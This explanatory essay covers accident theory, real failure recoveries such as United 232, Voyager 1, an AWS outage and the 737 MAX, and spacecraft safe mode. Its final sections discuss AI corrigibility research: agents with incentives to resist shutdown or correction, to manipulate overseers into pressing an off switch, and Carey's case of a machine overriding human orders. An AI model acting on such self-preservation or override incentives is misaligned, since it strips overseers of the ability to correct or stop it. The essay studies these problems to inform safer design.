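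Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents likely. The first is interactive complexity, in which parts affect one another in ways that are unfamiliar and hard to see. The second is tight coupling, in which one event leads to the next quickly and automatically, leaving people little chance to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because its physics department could carry on if sociology collapsed. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, because one stopped station halts the line and everyone can see why. Perrow thought nuclear plants and large aircraft had both properties.

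Coincidences matter because faults can combine in so many ways. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts, each with a one in a thousand chance of being faulty on any given day. The chance that three particular parts are all faulty on the same day is one in a billion, but there are about 166 million ways to choose three parts. If only one in a thousand of those trios is dangerous, a dangerous combination will occur about once every 16 years in one plant, and about six times a year across a fleet of 100.

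Nobody could have identified the three fatal faults beforehand, because each looked like all the others that did no harm. Perrow therefore held that normal accidents are impossible to predict. By "normal" he meant inevitable in such systems rather than common, and he did not count the Challenger, Bhopal or Chernobyl disasters as normal accidents.

Critics have complained that this leaves the theory with very few accidents to explain. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems with few accidents, also question how common normal accidents are. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argued in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that even Perrow's model case was a failure of management. Eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer.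 The operators there noticed in time, but the operators at Three Mile Island never learned of it.

This damages Perrow's argument, because a combination that nobody could have predicted should not have had a precedent. The calculation above is also weak because it treats faults as independent. In a real plant, one careless maintenance shift can leave several valves in the wrong position. Shared causes like this make dangerous combinations more common than calculated, but they are also something managers can fix. Perrow's reasoning still seems right for some accidents, though it is hard to name one that everybody accepts.

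### When accepted knowledge is wrong

On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an 18-foot strip of its fuselage tore away. Passengers in the front rows sat strapped into their seats in the open air. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots managed to land.

Boeing had planned for a torn fuselage by dividing the aluminium skin into panels about ten inches square, with reinforcing straps between them, so a tear would open a small flap and release the cabin pressure gently. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew repeated flights would crack the metal, but they believed no crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections.

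Tests supported the designers' expectations. They pressurised and depressurised half a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's intended life, and found no major cracks. They expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade, so they also drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section. The skin flapped open safely, as they had predicted.

The test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued, but the aircraft that failed was 19 years old and had always operated in warm, salty air. Flaws in its bonding had let seawater seep between the layers of metal, and corrosion pushed the layers apart and strained the rivets. Tiny cracks formed around a whole row of rivet holes, then suddenly joined into a single crack more than 40 inches long, which ran past the straps that should have stopped it.

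Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one that happens because a technical belief turns out to be false even though people had good reasons to hold it. He argues that such accidents are inevitable because tests always simplify the world, and engineers must use their existing theories to decide what to leave out. If a theory is wrong, tests based on it may well miss the error. Boeing's engineers, for example, thought that fatigue depended on the number of flights, so that is what they tested.

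Epistemic accidents should be more common in novel designs, and they are likely to recur until somebody finds the cause. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up within four months of each other from metal fatigue. The first plane had fallen into the sea, and investigators did not find the cause until after the second crash.

Aloha 243 is a debatable example of an unanticipated failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the airline's maintenance programme, and the industry already knew that flaws in early 737 fuselages caused the skin to crack. According to the board's report, a passenger had noticed a crack while boarding but had not mentioned it. If "unanticipated" means that no earlier warning was detailed enough to act on, the cracking hardly qualifies, though the sudden joining of many small cracks comes closer.

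Downer replies that his argument does not depend on Aloha. If even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain, and some accidents result from false beliefs, then some accidents must result from false beliefs that were reasonable at the time. That is convincing, but it does not show how many such accidents there are. He also accepts that companies could use the idea to escape blame, and he has no simple test for telling a reasonable mistake from a negligent one.

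In *Rational Accidents*, Downer examines a puzzle in the record of modern aircraft. If tests cannot reveal every error, nobody should be able to build a machine with near-perfect reliability, yet jetliners appear to have it. Under American guidance, any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a hundred aircraft flying day and night more than 3,400 years.

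Jetliners are therefore safer than any test could have proved. In his earlier paper, Downer attributes this to a long history of accidents and a reluctance to adopt new designs. Manufacturers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials, despite the obvious advantages, because they had decades of experience with how aluminium fails. On this view, much of a new airliner's safety comes from lessons from the crashes of older ones. Perrow put large aircraft among the systems most prone to normal accidents, which is hard to reconcile with their safety record.

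### Unavoidable, or only expensive?

Highly optimized tolerance treats surprise as a matter of cost. Designers could protect the system against a rare condition, but they spend the money elsewhere. A bigger budget or a more cautious aim would reduce the damage, although some conditions will always have less protection than others. The number of contingencies is also a practical limit if the designers have listed the right variables, because they could check every contingency with enough time. Surprise is unavoidable only if no list of variables is ever complete, which is plausible, but counting contingencies does not prove it.

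Perrow's argument that surprise is unavoidable covers only systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. People can decide not to build those, or can build in more slack. Downer's argument applies to every system, because every design depends on beliefs that might be false. Experience makes surprises from false beliefs rarer but never rules them out.

Neither man claimed that most accidents are unavoidable. Some surprises are bound to happen, but that doesn't tell us whether a company should have foreseen a particular one. The failures counted in the previous section suggest that it often should have.

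The explanations also differ in how much people can gain from redesigning a system after it fails. They can gain a lot after an epistemic accident. For example, a corrected theory of metal fatigue protects every aircraft that engineers design or inspect with it. They gain less after a normal accident, because engineers can replace the valve and move the warning light, but the next accident will probably come from a different combination of failures. If the failure came from a shift in probabilities, they can move protection to the condition that has become more common, though with a fixed budget they have to take it from somewhere else. If they had left out a variable, they can add it to the table, which would give the washing machine's designers twelve rows to test instead of four.

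## What do people do when a system leaves its envelope?

Somebody usually has to deal with a system's failure before anyone can redesign the system, often without a procedure to follow. Investigators and operators have described this work in detail for an airliner that lost all its flight controls, a space probe with a failed memory chip, a cloud service whose automation erased an address it depended on, and an aircraft type that regulators grounded after two crashes.

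### Steering with the throttles

On 19 July 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 was cruising at 37,000 feet with 296 people on board when a disk in the DC-10's tail engine broke apart. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), fragments cut the lines of two of the three hydraulic systems. The third lost its supply hoses, which were mounted near the engine's pumps. Hydraulic pressure moved all the aircraft's control surfaces, and there was no manual backup. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered a total loss of hydraulics so unlikely that there was no procedure for it.

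The crew started with the checklist for shutting down an engine. While working through it, the flight engineer saw that the hydraulic gauges read zero. The first officer could not stop the aircraft from turning right and descending, so the captain reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings began to level. The crew then deployed a small air-driven generator to run a backup pump, but this restored no pressure.

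An off-duty United instructor sitting in first class offered to help. He reached the cockpit 13 minutes after the bang. The captain sent him back to look at the wings through the cabin windows, and he reported that the main control surfaces were not moving. He then took over the throttles, using both hands because the two remaining engines needed different settings.

With its tail surfaces stuck, the aircraft kept returning to one speed. Whenever it flew slower than that, the wings produced too little lift, so it descended and sped up. It then went too fast, climbed and slowed down again. Each cycle took about a minute. Small, well-timed changes in thrust could damp this motion, but they could take 20 to 40 seconds to have their full effect, so any correction in the last half-minute before landing was likely to come too late.

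The crew also radioed the airline's maintenance centre in San Francisco, which had no instructions beyond those the crew already had. Eighteen minutes into the conversation, the centre told them its engineers were still assembling.

An air traffic controller guided the flight to Sioux City, Iowa, and planned to use an 8,999-foot runway. The aircraft instead lined up with a closed 6,600-foot runway, and the captain accepted it because turning left was so difficult. The right wing dropped just before touchdown. The aircraft broke up and caught fire, and 111 people died. Another died a month later, and 184 survived.

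The intervention lasted 44 minutes and ended with the aircraft destroyed. Douglas, the manufacturer, began the redesign by announcing a new valve in September 1989. If fluid in one of the hydraulic systems runs low, the valve closes off that system's tail section and saves enough fluid for partial control. In July 1990 the FAA gave airlines a year to modify every DC-10.

### A dead chip in interstellar space

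Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, stopped sending readable data on 14 November 2023. It still received commands, but Scientific American reported that its transmissions had become "a repeating pattern of ones and zeros". The engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory did not need to intervene quickly, because nothing was getting worse. They also could not, because a radio signal took 22.5 hours to travel one way, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Voyager 1 Back in Action Thanks to JPL Engineers* notes. Each question and answer took 45 hours, so the team had time for at most 83 consecutive exchanges in the 156 days before the first repair.

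The engineers went back to old documents and manuals for the onboard computers, according to Universe Today. In early March they sent a command that prompted one computer to transmit the contents of its memory. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* reported that about 3 per cent of this memory was corrupt, probably because a single chip had failed. A particle from space might have hit the chip, or it might have worn out after 46 years.

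The team could not repair the chip, so they had to move the code stored on it. According to Sky & Telescope, no single free space in the memory could hold all the code, so they split it into pieces, stored them in different places and updated every reference to the old locations. They began on 18 April with the code that packages data about the spacecraft's condition. NASA (2024) described restoring science data as the next step, and by June all four working instruments were sending it again.

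This repair was partly recovery and partly redesign. The code did the same job as before, but the computer could now work without one of its original chips. Engineers usually replace a failed part, but they couldn't reach Voyager to do so.

### An outage that automation could not repair

On the night of 19 October 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lost access to DynamoDB, a database that many of the company's other services depend on. Software looks up the database's internet addresses in DNS. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly produces an updated plan for these addresses, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans.

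Each Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly. By the time it reached the database's main address in northern Virginia, its check was out of date, and it replaced a newer plan with an old one. A second Enactor, which had just applied the newest plan, then deleted old plans, including the one the slow Enactor had just put into effect. The deletion emptied the address record at 11:48 pm and prevented any Enactor from applying another plan.

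Engineers traced the errors to the address record in 50 minutes. By 1:15 am, they had used temporary measures to restore some of their own tools, which had also stopped working, and by 2:25 they had corrected all the records.

Restoring the database caused another failure. AWS rents out virtual machines, and a management program holds a temporary lease on each of the physical servers that run them. Many leases had expired during the outage, and the program now tried to renew them all. It had so many to process that the attempts timed out before it could finish, and each timeout added more work to the queue. Engineers had no recovery procedure for this. After trying several remedies, they limited incoming requests at 4:14 and restarted selected machines to clear the queues. The leases were back by 5:28.

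A backlog of network settings then made some healthy equipment fail its health checks. Automation kept taking this equipment out of service, so at 9:36 the engineers switched off part of the automation. The whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

AWS intervened by limiting requests and switching off the automatic removals. It restored the records and restarted the machines as part of the recovery. It also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the timing flaw before turning them back on. That fix would be the redesign. This account is the company's own and does not describe the remedies that failed.

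### Twenty months on the ground

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 28 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. The crew, who had an off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit, switched off the motor that MCAS was using and completed the flight.

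Indonesian investigators found that the captain's written report on the flight did not mention this remedy. The next morning another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. They didn't switch off the motor, and all 189 people on board died.

Boeing and the FAA responded by reminding pilots of an existing procedure for unwanted movement of the tail surface. Boeing began to revise the software while airlines kept flying the aircraft. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the motor after MCAS had pushed the nose down, but they were flying too fast to move the tail surface back by hand, and the crash killed 157 people.

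China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA followed on 13 March, after satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site showed similarities between the two accidents. This intervention protected passengers on every other 737 MAX. There was no separate recovery stage, because regulators would not let the aircraft return to service with its design unchanged.

The redesign took 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, and pilots can always overpower it. In June 2019, FAA pilots testing the revised software in a simulator found that a fault in a flight computer could also push the nose down. Boeing then changed the software so that the two flight computers check each other. The FAA also required simulator training before it lifted the grounding in November 2020.

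### What people supplied

In these cases people supplied a new description of the problem, new uses for existing parts, information from outside the system, a change of goal, and the authority to stop. Not every case needed all five.

People first described the failure, and that description largely determined what they tried. United's pilots first treated the problem as an engine failure, which had a checklist, and then realised that they had no controls. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA described the problem as an unwanted movement that pilots already knew how to stop, so their remedy was to remind the pilots. The remedy changed to redesigning the aircraft once investigators saw the problem as a design that could cause a crash because of one bad sensor.

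The clearest examples of new uses are the DC-10's engines, which the crew used to steer, and scattered parts of Voyager's memory. The 737 MAX's second sensor is a weaker example because it was already doing the same job, and Boeing only had to make MCAS use it.

Some of the outside information was easy to get. The instructor on Flight 232 looked out of a window, and Voyager's engineers read old manuals. But outside help is useful only if the helpers know something the people asking do not, and the maintenance staff in San Francisco had nothing to add.

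Changing the goal usually meant giving something up. The United captain gave up the longer runway, and AWS engineers turned away new requests so the system could finish the old ones. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) points out that American regulations let a captain break flight rules as far as an emergency requires. Without such permission, people might have seen the right trade-off but been unable to make it.

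The authority to stop mattered most for the 737 MAX and at AWS. It mattered less in the other cases because an aircraft can't stop in flight and Voyager was in no danger. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash but did not do so until after the second.

### Woods's theory of graceful extensibility

David Woods argues that every system eventually meets events outside its limits. He has a theory of how some systems keep working when that happens, an ability he calls graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness.

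Like that argument, the theory assumes that resources are finite and that the world keeps changing. As a system nears its boundary, it uses up its remaining ways of responding. Woods calls it saturated when it has none left. The AWS lease program was saturated, since it was working constantly but making no progress.

Woods also claims that no person, team or department can have enough adaptive capacity alone. In *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), an interview in the software engineering magazine Increment, he gives the example of an emergency room after a mass-casualty disaster. At some point it needs staff and space from the rest of the hospital, so other departments have to recognise that it is running out of capacity and be ready to help.

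Help from neighbours can make overload much rarer. Suppose two emergency rooms each have a 5 per cent chance of being overwhelmed on any given night, independently of each other, and that on a normal night either has room for the other's extra patients. Without sharing, at least one is overwhelmed on 9.75 per cent of nights. With sharing, patients go without a place only on the 0.25 per cent of nights when both have a surge. An epidemic removes most of this benefit because it fills both at once.

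Help also has to be ready before the crisis. Woods says NASA's mission control constantly practised handling anomalies to build teamwork for failures nobody had predicted. Flight 232 offers some support for this. United had been training its crews to work together for a decade, and the NTSB thought the pilots' cooperation showed the value of that training.

Woods says the key evidence for his theory comes from case studies. Researchers have compared cases in which people developed extra capacity as a system became more brittle with cases in which that capacity ran out and the system failed. Many of the studies come from hospitals, and others from military history. The studies show how people adapt, but researchers generally already know how a case ended when they judge whether there was enough capacity.

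Woods's theory of graceful extensibility is hard to refute. Hardly anyone would dispute its two assumptions. The prediction that every system will eventually meet a surprise has no deadline, so a system that has not met one yet is not a counterexample. Woods defines brittleness as too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation. If we judge only by the outcome, we will conclude that any hospital that collapsed had too little and any that coped had enough. The claim about neighbours has a similar problem, because we can always redraw the unit's boundary to include whoever helped.

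But researchers could test a more specific version of the theory. Woods proposes measuring how much of a system's capacity is in use and how much remains for new demands. Researchers could record both for a hundred emergency rooms, along with their arrangements for getting help, and predict which would be overwhelmed in the next surge. If emergency rooms with good arrangements for getting help did no better than isolated ones with the same resources, that would count against the theory. Until someone runs tests like this, the theory is more useful for deciding what to look for in a system than for predicting which system will fail.

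### Famous rescues are a selected sample

The cases people remember are a poor guide to how often improvisation works. In 1985, four years before Flight 232, a Japanese Boeing 747 lost all four of its hydraulic systems. Its crew also tried to steer with the engines, but the aircraft crashed and more than 500 people died. The 747 had also lost most of its tail fin, which made its emergency harder. Still, anyone who knew only about Flight 232 would overestimate how well steering by thrust works.

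The NTSB also reviewed two flights on which wide-body airliners lost three of their four hydraulic systems and landed safely on the remaining one. Four accidents are too few for statistics, but in these four the crews landed safely when a backup system survived and crashed when none did.

Investigators also had other DC-10 pilots fly the Sioux City emergency in a simulator. They could usually control the speed, the touchdown point or the rate of descent, but rarely all three at once. The NTSB concluded that training could not prepare crews for such a landing and that nobody could have landed the damaged aircraft successfully on a runway. It praised the crew highly, but its findings suggest that luck also affected how many people survived.

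Selection can also hide successful interventions. If the next flight had landed safely, few people outside Lion Air would have heard about the crew who switched off the motor on 28 October.

### How often do pilots prevent accidents?

Holbrook and colleagues use a Second World War story to illustrate the problem of missing successes. Allied planners wanted to add armour where returning bombers had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald told them to protect the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Aviation has the reverse problem, because investigators study the few flights that crash and largely ignore the millions that don't.

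Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate by a US government and industry group that crews have to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of flights. They also cite a fatal accident risk of 2 in 10 million for a passenger jet flight, and the common finding that human error is involved in up to 80 per cent of accidents. For 100 million flights, these figures imply 20 million flights with malfunctions and 20 fatal accidents, up to 16 of them involving human error. That is 1.25 million managed malfunctions for every fatal accident involving human error. Including non-fatal accidents, for a total of roughly one or two accidents per million flights, would reduce the ratio to between 125,000 and 250,000.

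These ratios don't show how many accidents pilots prevented. A malfunction that needs crew action may be a minor fault that the crew fixes with a checklist. The number of accidents prevented depends on how many malfunctions would have ended in a crash if the crew had done nothing, which the three figures don't include. The table shows how much the result changes with that number, again for 100 million flights.

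| Malfunctions that would have been fatal without the crew | Fatal accidents prevented | Prevented for each one involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 20,000,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 125 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 1.25 |

The first row is absurd because most malfunctions are nowhere near fatal. The second may be closer, but that is a guess. If the true figure were below about one in 1.25 million, people would have helped cause more fatal accidents than pilots prevented by handling malfunctions.

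The malfunction count also covers only what pilots do, whereas "human error" can include mistakes by mechanics and others. The NTSB traced the failed disk on Flight 232 to a fatigue crack that it estimated was nearly half an inch long when United's inspectors missed it 760 flights earlier. The accident would count as human error even though the pilots did better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Human error can also be one of several causes, so its involvement in 80 per cent of accidents does not mean that removing people would prevent 80 per cent of them.

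Other omissions make pilots look less useful than they are. The 20 per cent covers only malfunctions, but pilots also deal with bad weather, blocked runways and unexpected behaviour by the autopilot. It also leaves out actions taken before a problem develops. Holbrook and colleagues found examples of these in flight data, such as pilots slowing their descent early to avoid flying too fast near the ground.

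Holbrook and colleagues also cite a study of more than 10 million arrivals at American airports, in which only 12.4 per cent of flights fully followed the published height and route. Some crews may have been avoiding storms, but the data do not show why crews deviated, so we can't tell how many of the deviations made flights safer.

Even a reliable count of the accidents pilots prevent would not show whether people should keep the job, because it would compare pilots with no response at all. The alternative designers have in mind is an automated system that responds in the pilots' place. To compare the two, researchers would need to know how such a system handles the same malfunctions, including those its designers did not foresee.

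## Why is the failed system not asked to repair itself?

An automated system that took over from pilots would sometimes have to handle failures in its own hardware and software. Spacecraft designers already face this problem, because nobody can climb aboard to help. They usually program the spacecraft to stop most of its activity and wait for engineers on Earth rather than try to repair itself.

### Safe mode

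A Jet Propulsion Laboratory design rule, reproduced by NASA, requires onboard software to put a spacecraft into a safe, sustainable state without help after a fault that may affect the craft's health, safety or consumables. Engineers call this state safe mode. In safe mode, the craft must be able to receive commands from controllers and transmit at least a basic radio signal. In Popular Science's *How ‘safe mode’ protects space telescopes like Hubble and TESS*, the astronomer Sam Factor compares it to a house whose owners are away in winter, with the lights off and the heating on.

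NASA's Juno probe entered safe mode twice during a single pass of Jupiter in April 2025, about an hour before its closest approach and again 45 minutes after it (SatNews, 2025). Each time, Juno rebooted its computer, switched off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth, as its designers intended. Its science instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby. Juno took these steps by itself but depended on people to recover. The operations team restored the fast data link, and the spacecraft ran diagnostics on its flight software.

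Engineers sometimes choose to keep a failed system waiting while they investigate. JPL's *Mars Orbiter Puts Itself in Safe Mode Again* (2009) reported that the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter entered safe mode on 26 August 2009, for the fourth time that year. JPL's *Spacecraft Out of Safe Mode* explains that the orbiter's computer had spontaneously reset each time. After the first three resets, the orbiter was back at work within a few days. After the fourth, the team kept it in safe mode while they investigated the whole series. Under a simple rule to restart and carry on, the orbiter would have resumed work after the fourth reset as it had after the others.

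The length of the wait depends partly on what the engineers can find out. Another orbiter, Mars Odyssey, spent only about 21 hours in safe mode in July 2012. Its computer had not rebooted, so controllers could read diagnostic information from its memory, according to JPL's *Orbiter Enters, Then Exits, Standby Safe Mode* (2012).

Safe mode works only when waiting is safe. NASA's principle covers "non mission-critical cruise periods", but a probe braking into orbit can't stop and wait for help, and neither can an airliner in flight. The practice also reflects what engineers have so far been willing to trust spacecraft software to do, which doesn't show that no machine could do the repair.

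### Gaps in the model and damage to the repairer

Some reasons for relying on outside help come from the limits of particular machines. A program can diagnose a fault only if its model of the world can represent that fault. The washing machine whose designers forgot about room temperature might detect that the clothes were still dirty, but it could not trace this to a cold laundry room. Similarly, AWS's address software could not refill the record it had emptied.

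Designers could reduce this problem by adding variables or by giving the system enough general knowledge to produce explanations they never listed. People don't always start with the right model either. The crew of Flight 232 began with the checklist for a failed engine, and Voyager's engineers had to consult old manuals.

The failure may also damage the hardware or software needed to make the repair. On the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, the onboard computer that might have looked for the cause kept resetting. Voyager 1 lost some of its code when a chip failed. A separate diagnostic computer with its own power and memory would avoid much of this problem, and self-healing software already corrects some faults in the programs it monitors.

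### When the repairer shares the fault

However capable a system is, it may repeat its original mistake when it checks or repairs itself. If programmers misunderstand a requirement and base both the software and its self-test on that misunderstanding, the software will pass the test.

When two safeguards fail because of a shared weakness, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Flight 232 had three hydraulic systems, but all three had lines or hoses near the same engine. AWS ran three copies of the Enactor program independently, but every copy had the same timing flaw.

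Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that also defeats the other, these shared failures alone happen once in 10,000 times, which makes a double failure about a hundred times more likely.

In general, if each safeguard fails with probability p and a fraction b of the failures are shared, the probability that both fail is

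b · p + ((1 − b) · p)²

| Share of failures with a common cause | How often both safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |

Making safeguards more reliable helps less when some of their failures have a common cause. If two independent safeguards each become ten times more reliable, they fail together a hundred times less often. If a tenth of their failures have a common cause, they fail together only about ten times less often.

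This favours an independent repairer, though not necessarily a human one. A system's designers often hold the belief that made it fail, as Boeing's engineers did about fatigue in the 737 fuselage. A diagnostic program from another company, built from different data, might have less in common with the failed system than its designers do. To find out how much any two repairers have in common, researchers would have to measure how often they make the same mistakes.

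### Whose standard of success?

A repairer also needs to know what counts as a successful repair. Even if Juno's software could calculate the risk of switching its instruments back on halfway through a flyby, it would still need some way to weigh that risk against the observations it would lose by leaving them off. The value of those observations depends on what the scientists want to learn.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal without understanding the problems it was causing people. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replies that the program might well predict these effects, but they would not count as problems if people had left them out of the goal. A system that judges its own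 repairs by a faulty goal will therefore rate some harmful repairs as successes.

This reason is permanent in the sense that the purposes will always be people's. That doesn't mean people have to make or approve every repair. A machine could apply their standard without them if they could state completely what they wanted, but they usually can't.

A person or company must also be accountable for the change. Courts were able to consider whether TEPCO's executives should pay damages for the Fukushima accident, but a machine that redesigned itself could not pay damages or lose a licence. The law could hold its manufacturer responsible for whatever the machine changed, so accountability does not require a person to approve each change. Approval is also of little use if the person giving it cannot understand the change.

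### The lava problem

A machine's stated goal can omit something its designer cares about. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function (a rule that scores each outcome) that scores dirt above grass. She doesn't think of lava, so its score is arbitrary, and the robot may drive straight into it.

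Their remedy is to treat Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants rather than as its definition. The robot considers many possible true reward functions. It assumes that Alice was likely to write a particular function if the resulting behaviour would have served her true wishes in the places she had in mind when writing it:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The number β represents how good a designer the robot assumes Alice to be. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

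The training environment contained no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. Alice's choice therefore gives no evidence for either. The robot is uncertain about lava but fairly confident about dirt and grass.

Here is an example of how the robot can use this uncertainty. Suppose it loses 1 point per step and can reach the target in four steps through one square of lava or in eight steps around it. It considers +10, 0 and −10 equally likely values for the lava square.

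| Route | Lava worth +10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 6 | −4 | −14 | −4 | −14 |
| Around it | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average reward drives through the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot cautious by having it pick the route with the best worst case, which goes around the lava.

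In a simulated grid world where lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps and none of the training map, the cautious robot drove into lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also avoided squares that looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still worked well when Alice's reward depended directly on those numbers. When it depended on a program that sorted squares into dirt, grass and target, every method did worse, because the program sometimes labelled lava as target.

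The method can fail if none of the reward functions the robot considers is close to the true one. The robot's caution also makes it avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, because nothing in the table depends on whether the unknown square is lava or treasure.

This procedure protects the robot roughly as safe mode protects a spacecraft. It doesn't repair the reward function, because the missing information is in Alice's head. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask her follow-up questions. A system with more general knowledge could work out for itself that lava destroys robots, but it might still have to ask whether Alice would sacrifice the robot to get the gold.

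### Machines that accept correction

Asking Alice is useful only if the machine then lets her change it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Any systems it creates must also be corrigible.

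An agent, in this context, is a program that chooses whichever action has the highest expected score under some goal. If the programmers replace that goal, the agent will probably score worse by the original one. It therefore has an incentive to prevent the replacement, even if it has no survival instinct and can tell that the programmers made a mistake in the original goal.

Soares and colleagues think that penalizing an agent for resisting correction would leave it searching for forms of resistance that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist, and they studied a simple version of the problem in which programmers can press a shutdown button.

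Suppose the agent expects to score 10 by carrying on. If shutting down scores 0, it can gain by stopping people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutting down scores 20, it can gain by getting them to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. A technique called utility indifference adjusts the score for shutting down so that it always equals the score the agent expects if nobody presses the button.

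Utility indifference creates strange incentives because it makes the agent value each plan by what it expects in the cases where the button stays unpressed. In one example, the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the plan's value rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads more likely.

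The technique also gives the agent no reason to build its own obedience into the systems it creates. If the agent wrote software for construction machinery, it would not make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the machinery stopped when somebody pressed the button. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal yet met all their requirements.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to give a machine a positive reason to keep its off switch working. The robot in the paper aims to serve a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. Once it has a plan, it can act immediately and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the person decide.

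Suppose the planned action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the person. Acting immediately is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers and the person judges perfectly, the person allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −8, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. The robot does best to leave the switch alone because the person's decision contains information that the robot lacks.

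A judge who makes mistakes is less useful. If the judge errs at rate e, good actions go ahead only a fraction 1 − e of the time, and bad ones go ahead a fraction e of the time. Deferring is then worth

0.5 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × 8 × e = 5 − 9e

This beats acting as long as e is below 4/9, or about 0.44. A judge who decides by tossing a coin is worse than no judge at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. (Their own model of error is more generous than a fixed rate, because it makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake.)

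The advantage of deferring also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. The table uses the same two payoffs and varies the probability that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
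| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of what a person wants gains nothing by deferring to them, even if their judgement is perfect, and does worse by deferring if they might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the person signals their preferences. If the person's judgement is imperfect, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

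Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified produced less value for the person, and that the loss grew with the number of available actions. In their game, a program that knew the person's preferences and made few mistakes would serve just as well as a human judge.

### What the game leaves out

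The game assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right things, which is doubtful if the design left something out. Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent can be unsure about details while its basic goal is wrong. In their example, an agent designed to maximise people's internal satisfaction might try to learn which drugs satisfy people most, but would still resist if people tried to switch it off to stop the drugging.

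In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) worked out a case in which programmers have a 10 per cent chance of giving the reward function the wrong sign, an error the machine cannot detect. Independently, a certain action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50 to the person. With the wrong sign, the machine values the −50 outcome at +54, so it rates the action as worthwhile whichever value is correct. In 5 per cent of cases, it therefore causes a loss of 50 whatever the person orders. The average loss across all cases is 2.5, more than the largest possible gain of 2.

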